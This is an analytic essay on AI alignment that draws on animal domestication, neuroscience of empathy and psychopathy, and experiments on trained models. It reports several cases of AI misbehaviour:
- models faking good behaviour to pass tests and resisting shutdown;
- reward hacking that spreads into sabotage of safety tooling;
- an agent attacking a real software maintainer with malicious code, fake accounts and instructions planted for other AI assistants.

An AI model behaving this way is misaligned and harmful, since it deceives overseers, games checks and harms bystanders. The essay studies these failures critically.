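Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for killing. AI systems could also "go feral", as escaped animals do, if they began copying themselves without human permission and competing for computing power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

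They don't think competition between companies amounts to blind selection, because customers prefer safe products. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, gives the example of aviation, which is fiercely competitive and has become much safer. He also admits that domestication has limits. Dogs still bite and disobey, and cattle still struggle when someone tries to kill them. Thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation that blind selection produced.

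Aviation is an encouraging example only for faults that tests and accidents reveal. A weak wing is just as weak when an inspector is on board, but a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might behave better in order to be selected.

Boudry and Friederich discuss the possibility that a system could hide its selfishness during selection, and reply that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, because a system that hides its selfishness must have got it from somewhere other than the selection. But developers need to know whether a selfish system would pass their tests, wherever its selfishness came from. A system might become selfish because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument outside the scope of their paper, so their case for guided selection is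 incomplete as a case for safety.

### How much a test removes

Testers can select only the candidates that look good to them. Christiano accepts a strong version of this problem in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He says that, beyond some level of ability, AI systems with many different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so is a way to keep their influence.

The effect of a test depends on how differently good and bad candidates do on it. Let *m* be the share of candidates that are misaligned with the developers' wishes, *p* the chance that a misaligned candidate passes, and *q* the chance that an aligned one does. The misaligned share of those that pass is

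*mp* / [*mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*].

Suppose that 10% of candidates are misaligned, and that a fifth of those pass the test, along with every aligned candidate. Out of 100 candidates, 2 misaligned and 90 aligned ones survive, so about 2% of the survivors are misaligned. If the misaligned candidates all recognise the test, as some current models sometimes can, and behave well until it is over, all 100 candidates survive. The misaligned share is still 10%, but the developers are more confident than before.

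A test can even raise the share of misaligned candidates. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are misaligned and always give the answer the testers want to hear, while a fifth of the 90 aligned ones fail because they admit to a doubt or mistake. Then 10 misaligned and 72 aligned candidates pass, and the misaligned share rises from 10% to 12%.

The breeding experiments avoided this problem because the animals didn't understand the test: a frightened fox didn't know that wagging its tail would get it chosen to breed. The people in Christiano's thought experiment would know what the breeders wanted, and some would have good reason to fake it. The success with foxes and hens is therefore better evidence about systems that don't understand their tests than about those that do.

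### Repeated tests and internal tests

Testing again helps a great deal if the results are independent, meaning that a misaligned candidate that passed one test is no more likely than any other misaligned candidate to pass the next. It helps much less if the same misaligned candidates keep passing. The table continues the example above, in which 10% of candidates start out misaligned and every aligned one passes. In the middle column, a tenth of the misaligned candidates pass every test and the rest have a one-in-nine chance of passing each test, so a fifth of all misaligned candidates still pass the first one.

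| Number of tests | Results are independent | A tenth of misaligned candidates always pass | All misaligned candidates always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 10% |

The first two columns are identical after one test, so a developer couldn't tell from the first pass rate which situation applied. After three tests, either about one survivor in 1,100 or one in 90 would be misaligned. If the developer copied a survivor, every copy would share its faults.

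Tests are more likely to be independent if they measure different things and different people design them. Ten versions of the same ethics quiz won't catch a candidate that has worked out what the quiz is for. It would help more to combine long tasks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and trials in which several systems work together, as in Muir's cages.

Internal tests examine the network's activity instead of its behaviour, much as the blood tests checked whether tame foxes were calm. A candidate that behaves perfectly might still fail one. Suppose an internal test catches half of the misaligned candidates that pass the behavioural tests and never rejects an aligned one. It would reduce the misaligned share from 10% to about 5% in the worst column of the table, and from 1.1% to about 0.6% after three tests in the middle column.

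Nobody knows the true value of *p* for any of these tests. Researchers can estimate it by giving models hidden aims on purpose and counting how many the test catches. But a model that acquired a bad aim by accident may be harder to catch than one researchers built for the exercise.

Retraining candidates that fail can leave more misaligned ones than discarding them. Belyaev didn't breed from aggressive foxes, but a company may prefer to retrain a model that was expensive to make. In the original example, 8 of the 100 candidates are misaligned and fail. Suppose retraining corrects 6 of them but only teaches the other 2 to pass the test. Counting the 2 misaligned candidates that passed the first time, 4 of the 100 are now misaligned, roughly twice the share that would remain if the company had discarded all 8.

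The same thing can happen to an internal test if developers train a model until the warning sign disappears, because training may hide the sign without removing the aim. They can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training and returning to an earlier version of the model when a candidate fails one. Even then, if they keep trying new versions until one passes, they are selecting for whatever gets past that test.

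## Copying the social instincts of the human brain

Belyaev's team bred tame foxes without knowing what makes a fox's brain tame. Cannell instead wants engineers to find out how brains produce kindness, build the same mechanism into a machine and improve on it. They would still need to test the machine, but they would have some reason to expect a good result beforehand.

Darwin thought that the human moral sense grew out of the parental and social instincts of mammals. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, reports that recent research supports this view, but warns that changes in how people raise children may be altering that moral sense. If both points are right, engineers would have to copy an instinct and also supply something like the childhood it needs to develop.

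### How Cannell's agent would learn to care

The agent in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* starts out wanting only empowerment. A common way to measure this is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is what the agent does, *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards, and *I* is the information, in bits, that each carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, *E* is just the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can stay still or step onto any of four neighbouring squares can reach five states, which gives 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.6. In a locked cupboard it can reach only one, which gives zero, the same as being dead.

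An agent that tries to raise this number will explore, collect tools and learn how its world works, even if nobody rewards it. It will also resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Cannell thinks general intelligence needs such a drive, and agrees that the drive is dangerous by itself.

An agent that grows up among others has to predict them, so it will learn what they want. Cannell expects this to happen without special effort. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the agent's own motives, because engineers can't know beforehand where the knowledge will form. Genes can't contain that information either, and Cannell thinks evolution got round this problem by using what he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching".

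Babies have an innate face detector, which Cannell considers little more than a detector of smiley faces. As the cortex learns, it forms a far better concept of a face. The innate detector and the learned concept tend to be active at the same time, which helps the brain connect them. The baby's innate reactions to faces can then use the better concept.

The innate detector can be quite inaccurate and still provide a useful training signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face is in view during 200 of 1,000 moments, and that the detector responds in 80% of those and 10% of the other 800. A learned circuit that responded to faces and nothing else would agree with the detector in 880 moments. Suppose another circuit responded to round things, which were in view during 100 of the moments with a face and 100 of those without. It would agree with the detector in only about 740.

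Matching can go wrong if early experience is unusual. People rarely feel attracted to those they grew up with, which normally prevents incest, but siblings who grew up apart lack this protection. An AI that met people only on video might have a similar problem. The concepts of a person and of a moving picture of a person would match its detector equally well, so it might come to care about the pictures.

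Empathy would need innate detectors for signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and dilated pupils. Cannell would rather not copy all of these detectors. Engineers could instead let a first agent learn about others in a simulation, then search its network for the circuit that represents what others want. They could build a trimmed copy of that circuit into later agents as their innate detector.

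Control then passes from the agent's own interests to everyone else's. In simplified form, the agent maximises

(1 − *w*) × *E*(self) + *w* × [*k*₁*E*₁ + *k*₂*E*₂ + …],

where *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are the empowerment of the others, and *w* rises from 0 to 1 as the agent matures. Cannell would set the weights, *k*, higher for others who are themselves kind. He uses their empowerment because it is easier to estimate than their detailed wishes. In 2021 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained simple simulated agents to help others by increasing the number of states those others could reach. Cannell notes that these agents did not have to find a concept inside a complicated learned model, which he considers the main difficulty.

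People sometimes give up options to get what they want, for example by marrying, having a child or taking religious vows. An AI that cared more about their options than their wishes might try to stop them.

A selfish agent would also have reason to prevent the handover. It would refuse to be made kind, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him murderous. Cannell's agents never face this choice, because the change is part of growing up and they know nothing about computers, but an AI that had read about its own design might face it.

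In Cannell's most elaborate test, an agent that has won overwhelming magical power can sacrifice its own life to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or it can rule forever without them. Engineers could also restore the losers and let them choose which of several finished worlds to live in, so that those affected would judge the winner. But Cannell is mainly testing designs. He budgets for one more training run outside the simulation, which would produce an AI with the same design but a different upbringing. He thinks upbringing largely determines what a mind becomes, so this AI might not behave as the simulated agent did.

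### One general drive or many special ones

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also wants AI researchers to borrow from nature, an approach he calls biomimetic, but he draws a different lesson from it than Cannell, who relies on one general drive with a few corrections. Miller thinks animals have many specialised drives because a single measure of success would be too slow, too unreliable and too easy to cheat. Many insects, for instance, die before their young hatch, so they can't learn from experience which mates were a good choice and need to have their preferences beforehand.

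Miller therefore expects different parts of AI alignment to need different solutions. Protecting a system from hackers might resemble immune defence, sharing electricity with people might resemble food-sharing among primates, and a robot nanny might need something like the instincts of relatives who help raise a child.

Byrnes also thinks people have many innate drives, but he replied to Miller that an animal deciding between two actions still has to weigh everything together somehow. Giving an AI a set of good drives doesn't determine what it will do when those drives conflict. An AI may also need far fewer drives than an animal, since it doesn't have to find a mate or avoid rotten meat.

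### Byrnes's sketch of compassion and spite

Byrnes has spent several years trying to work out which innate drives make people kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with almost no knowledge. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a remarkable synthesis of the research.

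Fear of spiders shows how the parts work together. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to small, skittering things by making the heart race and drawing attention to them. While attention is on the spider, the learning subsystem learns which thoughts go with a racing heart. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind you is enough to set off the reaction.

Other people's feelings are harder, because no sense organ detects them. Byrnes proposes this sequence:

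1. Innate detectors respond to a human face, voice, touch or way of walking.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to signals from its own body.
3. The cortex is now representing the other person, so any feeling it represents is probably theirs.
4. Circuits that learned to recognise the brain's own feelings pass this one to the steering subsystem.

Suppose you have often been stressed, so your brain has learned the pattern that goes with stress. You look up at your colleague Zoe, who seems stressed, and seeing her activates the same pattern. Since your brain is briefly ignoring your own body, the steering subsystem can treat the stress as Zoe's.

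It then produces a reward, which we can write roughly as

*R* = *a* × *f* × *v*.

Here *v* is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems, *f* runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and *a* is how important the encounter feels, which the body registers as arousal. If you like your neighbour and your boss equally but meetings with your boss feel three times as important, your boss's smile is three times as rewarding. If *f* is negative, the other person's misery is pleasant, so the same circuit produces both compassion and spite.

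Byrnes thinks the wish for approval also comes from this circuit. The circuit responds most strongly to eye contact, and someone looking you in the eye is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular.

A 2006 experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues fits this account well. In it, 32 people played a game for money, then had their brains scanned while they watched the other players in pain. Both men and women showed activity in pain-related brain areas when a fair player was hurt. In men, this response was much weaker when an unfair player was hurt, and an area associated with reward became more active, especially in the men who most wanted revenge.

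That doesn't confirm the proposed circuit, since many other arrangements would give the same result. Byrnes is confident of the division into learning and steering, fairly happy with the four steps, and much less sure of the circuit for compassion and spite. He can suggest which brain regions to search but can't name the cells.

### Why some people lack concern for others

Psychopathy, which affects perhaps one or two adults in a hundred, is a natural test of any such account. Byrnes has said he is interested in the group of personality disorders that includes it because whatever makes most people kind to friends and family evidently isn't working normally in people who have them.

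The formula shows how a modest difference could have a large effect. Suppose helping someone takes 1 unit of effort and seeing their relief brings 2 units of reward. If *a* falls to 40% of its usual value, the relief brings only 0.8 units and helping is no longer worthwhile. The person would stop helping, despite being as clever and as good at reading faces as before.

Genes seem to influence how callous a child is. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied thousands of pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. Upbringing can still change the outcome. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families and found that toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, but that frequent praise and encouragement from the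 adoptive mother protected them.

In the best-known brain-based theory, psychopathy stems from a problem in the amygdala, which helps people respond to signs of fear in others. Yaling Yang and colleagues (2009) found that the amygdala was 17 to 19% smaller in 27 psychopathic people than in 32 others. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) studied 19 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger, and found that their right amygdala was about 8% larger than average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. If concern for others varies along a scale, engineers might be able to give an AI more of it than most people have.

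But these studies are small, and Philip Deming and colleagues (2022) reviewed two decades of brain scans and found that most results for the amygdala in psychopathy were null. A woman known as S.M. lost the amygdala on both sides to a rare disease. She feels almost no fear, but people who have studied her describe her as friendly, so a missing amygdala can't be the whole explanation of psychopathy.

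Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men films of hands touching each other lovingly, painfully or dismissively. The offenders' brains responded less than the other men's in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seem to have been able to empathise but not in the habit of doing so unasked. This fits Byrnes's view that compassion depends on involuntary shifts of attention, though he didn't design his account to explain this result.

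*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more optimistic. It suggests that people constantly simulate one another, and that this already brings a weak desire to give others what they want. If so, an AI that modelled people well might start to care about them. But skilled manipulators model their victims well without caring about them. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that manipulators simulate others only when it is useful, as Meffert's offenders did, but an AI might do the same.

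Brain damage early in life can have a similar effect. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose frontal lobes had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes, yet they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and reasoned about moral problems like young children. People who suffer such damage as adults often behave badly too, but they usually still know what is right. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that the relevant parts of the brain must be intact during childhood for a person to learn concern for others.

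This is worrying for anyone who wants to copy the circuit, because one wrong setting could produce an agent that was capable, charming and indifferent to people. Nobody could detect the mistake from the agent's intelligence.

### Why blindness does not have the same effect

The blind people in Turner's argument come to care about others without ever seeing a face. Selma Fraiberg, who studied blind babies in the 1960s and 1970s, saw them smile at their mothers' voices within the first months. If Byrnes is right, we should expect this, because voices and touch trigger the same innate circuit as faces.

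Suppose the brain has four independent ways of detecting a person, any one of which is enough, and each fails in 5% of people (the numbers are invented). All four would fail in about one person in 160,000. But if every signal then has to pass through a single circuit that also fails in 5% of people, about one person in 20 will lack concern for others. Blindness removes one of several inputs, while psychopathy may affect a part they all share. Engineers could give an AI spare copies of the shared part too, but copies with the same design flaw would fail together.

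Brain scans have partly undermined Turner's claim that blind people's concept of a person forms in a different place from sighted people's. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2009) found that people blind from birth used the same regions as sighted people to think about what others believe. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that when blind people touched 3D-printed faces, the region that responds to faces in sighted people became active. Genes therefore seem to influence roughly where such concepts form. But each region contains millions of nerve cells, so Turner could reply that genes still can't contain information about which of them represent a particular thought.

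Blindness can also impair social development. Blind children often take longer than sighted children to understand that others can hold false beliefs, and more of them show traits associated with autism. Most catch up, perhaps because they learn from conversation what they can't see.

In 2022 Turner and Pope argued that alignment researchers were neglecting evidence from human minds. Yudkowsky had said in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows how to use rewards to make a system care about particular things in the world, as opposed to its own sensations or the reward itself. Turner and Pope replied that nearly every child comes to care about things in the world this way. A father would refuse a drug that made him falsely believe his starving children were well fed, even though the belief would feel good. His brain somehow produced that concern through innate rewards and ordinary learning.

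This is a good reason to study how individual people come to have values, whether or not evolution got what it selected for. It is less useful as reassurance, because some people do give up their families for heroin, and we don't know which features of human learning prevent everyone else from doing the same.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said that people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive, and that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He thought a caring AI would choose to keep these instincts because it wouldn't want people to die, but he admitted that he didn't know how to give them to an AI.

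Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of such males, and the males stopped attacking the pups and groomed them. When the researchers destroyed these cells in females, they lost much of their interest in caring for pups. These results offer some encouragement, because they show that a small, innate part of the brain can switch an animal between violence and care. But the switch works only because the rest of the mouse's brain can already produce grooming, and nobody has found where an equivalent switch would go in an artificial network.

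Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the same conference that Hinton's framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Babies have very little of either, because the mother who responds to their crying also decides what they eat, where they live and which medicines they take. People might survive under an AI that treated them this way, but they wouldn't be free. Hinton could answer that good parents want their children to become independent, but he would then need to copy that wish into the AI as well.

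Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said Hinton's idea was a simpler version of one he had proposed for years, in which engineers build fixed objectives and limits into AI. He named empathy and submission to humans as the two most important. Requiring submission avoids the problem of an overbearing parent, but Hinton thinks that submission can't last.

Maternal love also has limits. Evolution made mothers care most about their own children, sometimes at the expense of other people's. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* calls parenthood evolution's solution to the alignment problem but adds that many parents neglect or abuse their children. Adoptive parents are a better precedent for AI because they show that devotion doesn't require shared genes.

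### Leaving out the worst human instincts

Human social instincts also produce favouritism, rivalry and cruelty. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats would free a trapped stranger only if it belonged to a strain they had lived with. White rats raised among black-hooded ones freed black-hooded strangers but left white strangers trapped. Experience changed which strangers the rats helped, but they still didn't help all of them.

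Byrnes thinks engineers could remove some of this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he distinguishes four drives and would probably keep only two.

| Drive | What feels good | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend is happy | Keep |
| Approval Reward | A friend is happy with me | Keep |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy is suffering | Leave out |
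| Provocation Reward | I have upset an enemy | Leave out |

In the formula above, this means never letting *f* fall below zero. An AI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But Byrnes worries that an AI that never felt a major human emotion might fail to recognise it in people, because his circuit uses the brain's own feelings to detect those of others. The AI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

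A study of rats gives another reason for caution about leaving emotions out. In 2016 Bartal and colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats still opened a container to get chocolate, but they mostly stopped freeing trapped companions. Their helpfulness seems to have depended on feeling some distress, and Cannell's plan to omit fear and sadness might remove that distress.

Even the two good drives can cause harm. An extremely powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because that would make them feel good. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI take pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes. He doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

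### Kindness without equals or a childhood

Byrnes's biggest concern in *My AGI safety research* (2025) was that human social instincts may work as we want only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society among people of similar power. An AI might think a hundred times faster and have no equals.

Byrnes argues both sides of this in the 2026 essay. People may be honest largely because they imagine someone catching them in a lie, and an AI clever enough to be sure it wouldn't be caught would have nothing to stop it from lying. But Byrnes also says he feels bad about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and feels fine about annoying people with an opinion he believes. He concludes that this kind of pride can survive a large difference in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

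Byrnes thinks honesty develops best from something the mind already enjoys. If people praise an AI for honesty, it may learn to seem honest, which is easier. An AI that hates being confused and loves understanding things may come to admire others who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes's favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the dangers of AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem worse.

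One problem he hasn't solved is how long an AI should keep learning what is good from people's reactions. If it never stops, it may find ways to produce the right reactions without doing anything good. If it stops, its feelings will stay attached to old ideas while its understanding of the world keeps changing. People face the same difficulty, but they change more slowly and can argue with one another about it.

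An AI's lack of a childhood may be easier to deal with. *Endogenous alignment* points out that adults can teach a one-year-old not to hit because children already have instincts that make them teachable. Byrnes suggests that an AI with suitable instincts could watch videos of people and talk with carefully chosen adults. Its developers would have an advantage over parents because they could decide whom it admired. But no one has tried this with a mind that learns as a child does, so there is no evidence yet about what such an upbringing would leave out.

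No one has a complete map of the brain's circuits either. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has over half a million times as many. Byrnes replies that engineers need to understand only the small part that contains the social drives, and he thinks a full map of a mouse brain is years rather than decades away. Even with a wiring map, engineers would still have to work out what each circuit does.

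### Whether any of this applies to language models

Byrnes is planning for an AI that learns like a brain, and guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. Language models were still improving in late 2026, and they have no hypothalamus into which social instincts could be copied. Any concern they show for people comes from human writing and later training. Some of that training rewards answers that people like. This resembles Approval Reward without Sympathy Reward, and a person with only Approval Reward might well become a flatterer.

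If AI companies keep building language models, most of the details in Cannell's and Byrnes's plans may never matter. Safe AI would still be possible. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* recommends working on both human-like instincts and ways to control an AI's motives directly, since either approach might prove impossible and the two can support each other.

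The separation between understanding people and caring about them also appears in language models. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened patterns of activity associated with psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness inside Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The model became far more callous and exploitative in made-up situations, but remained just as good at recognising what people felt. It may have learned this combination from human descriptions of people with these traits. Whatever the cause, a model's skill at reading emotions is no evidence that it will treat anyone well.

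## What experiments on trained AI systems add

Berg and Lulla made a language model callous and measured the result, so they didn't have to reason from psychopaths to machines. Researchers have now run many experiments on trained systems, and some people think these make the comparison with evolution unnecessary.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in January 2026 that people can now watch how trained systems behave in situations their training didn't cover, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than a distant analogy with evolution. The contributor compared this to estimating the casualties of a coming war. The average of past wars is useful if nothing else is known, but it hardly matters once we know who is fighting and how. The contributor thinks evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, and still accepts that a process can select for one thing and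 produce a mind that wants another, but denies that evolution can support any stronger conclusion.

A small calculation shows why this is persuasive. Suppose the analogy suggests a failure rate of 50%, and we give it as much weight as 10 observations. We then watch an AI system 500 times and see 5 failures. The combined estimate is

(5 + 5) / (10 + 500) ≈ 2%.

If the analogy had suggested 10% instead, the estimate would be about 1.2%. People who disagreed strongly about evolution would now nearly agree about this system. But they would agree only about how it behaves in conditions like those of the test, and pessimists mainly worry about systems that don't exist yet.

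In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticise the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can test a theory about training if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They add that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by current models, such as cheating on coding tasks and praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and very human, so they are poor evidence that training produces alien motives.

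Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence because its developer trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the colleague, unlike the chatbot, wasn't trained to seem friendly.

In a comment on the essay, one reader gives the more important reply, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is reasonable, because a system that can't escape has no chance to show whether it would. But if good behaviour today is weak evidence about much stronger systems, so is bad behaviour, and pessimists can't count the cases in the appendix as support. Experiments that identify why a system behaves badly are more useful to both sides than counts of good and bad behaviour, because the same cause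 might still operate in a stronger system.

### Proxies in video games

The argument from genetic fitness predicts that a trained system can pursue a proxy that no longer matches the real target in new surroundings. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in a simple video game. They trained agents to run and jump through thousands of levels, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

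In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared its world with an expert that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner too, even though its inputs showed that it was losing points.

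Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In both cases the agent's skills carried over to the new situation but its aim did not, which is the combination Soares fears. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often. Such small networks also may not have had a goal, only a habit of running right.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only a few per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. Someone training a general assistant has to guess which of the many regularities in the data the assistant might have learned instead of the intended aim.

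### Bad code and villains

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between what people train a model to do and what it learns. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. The model learned to write flawed code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazis, give dangerous advice and say that AI should enslave humanity.

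On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned with ordinary human values, compared with none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions, about 6% were misaligned. The model still answered most questions normally, but the training had affected its answers on subjects with no obvious connection to code.

In a control experiment, the team trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't have been responsible. The outcome apparently depended on what sort of character would write the code, which might be a saboteur in the first case and a teacher's assistant in the second.

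Later work supports this explanation. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports advice, even in a model with only half a billion weights. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. The researchers could make a model behave worse by strengthening the pattern or better by weakening it. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers also restored normal behaviour.

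This result partly supports each side of the argument about evolution. Betley's team did not want a model that praised Nazis, and a developer who accidentally trained on careless code would not have wanted one either, so training can produce aims that nobody intended. But the model had adopted the role of a villain, which it had learned from human writing, so its aims were not strange by-products like a taste for sucralose. This fits Barnett and colleagues' view that the failings of language models are human ones. That is limited comfort, because a very capable villain would be dangerous even if its failings were human.

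### How cheating spreads

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, but a company might supply them by accident, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "reward hacking" when models settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

In 2025 a team at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested whether this could happen in a real company's training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then picked coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating and trained the model on them. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could run.

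At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse on all six of the team's measures of misalignment. It had not been trained on the other misconduct they measured. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. One target was a tool for detecting the kind of cheating it had learned.

Ordinary safety training, which used prompts that looked like conversations, only partly solved the problem. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and adding a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With the added line, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to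 90%.

The computer security class helps explain the last result. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't teach people to lie to their families, because bluffing is part of the game. If the instructions permit a trick, using it is no longer evidence of being a cheat, and training doesn't strengthen a cheat's other habits. Because the researchers changed only this line of the instructions, they can be fairly sure that it made the difference. A developer using this remedy would still have a model that cheats at coding, and would have to suspect beforehand that the tasks could be cheated.

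The test of sabotage was artificial, but a separate experiment suggests that the spread from minor to serious cheating doesn't depend on this one setting. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 model-written tasks and found that training a model on cheating that does little damage makes it more likely to cheat when the stakes are higher.

Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

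Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Vaid changed only the label on it, and most agents copied it even when it was marked "rejected". The effect also lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

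These agents did not fail independently, which weakens the hope that many decent agents will restrain a few bad ones. The experiments don't show whether worse conduct than cheating would spread as easily. But they suggest that a company should remove a cheat from the shared record instead of only marking it as wrong, because other agents can still copy it if it stays there.

### An attack on a real programmer

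In July 2026 an AI agent misbehaved towards someone who was not part of any experiment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

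Nearly all of this came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of the model's 43 runs, which leaves one of the other 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute has found no resulting harm.

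Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it was only mistaken, the fault would be closer to a delusion than to bad aims. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the attack with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

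After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 additions it did so in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

So a prohibition affected Mythos 5 far more than the facts about its victim did. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of the answers that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. All the bad reasons supported the conclusion that allowed it to finish the task.

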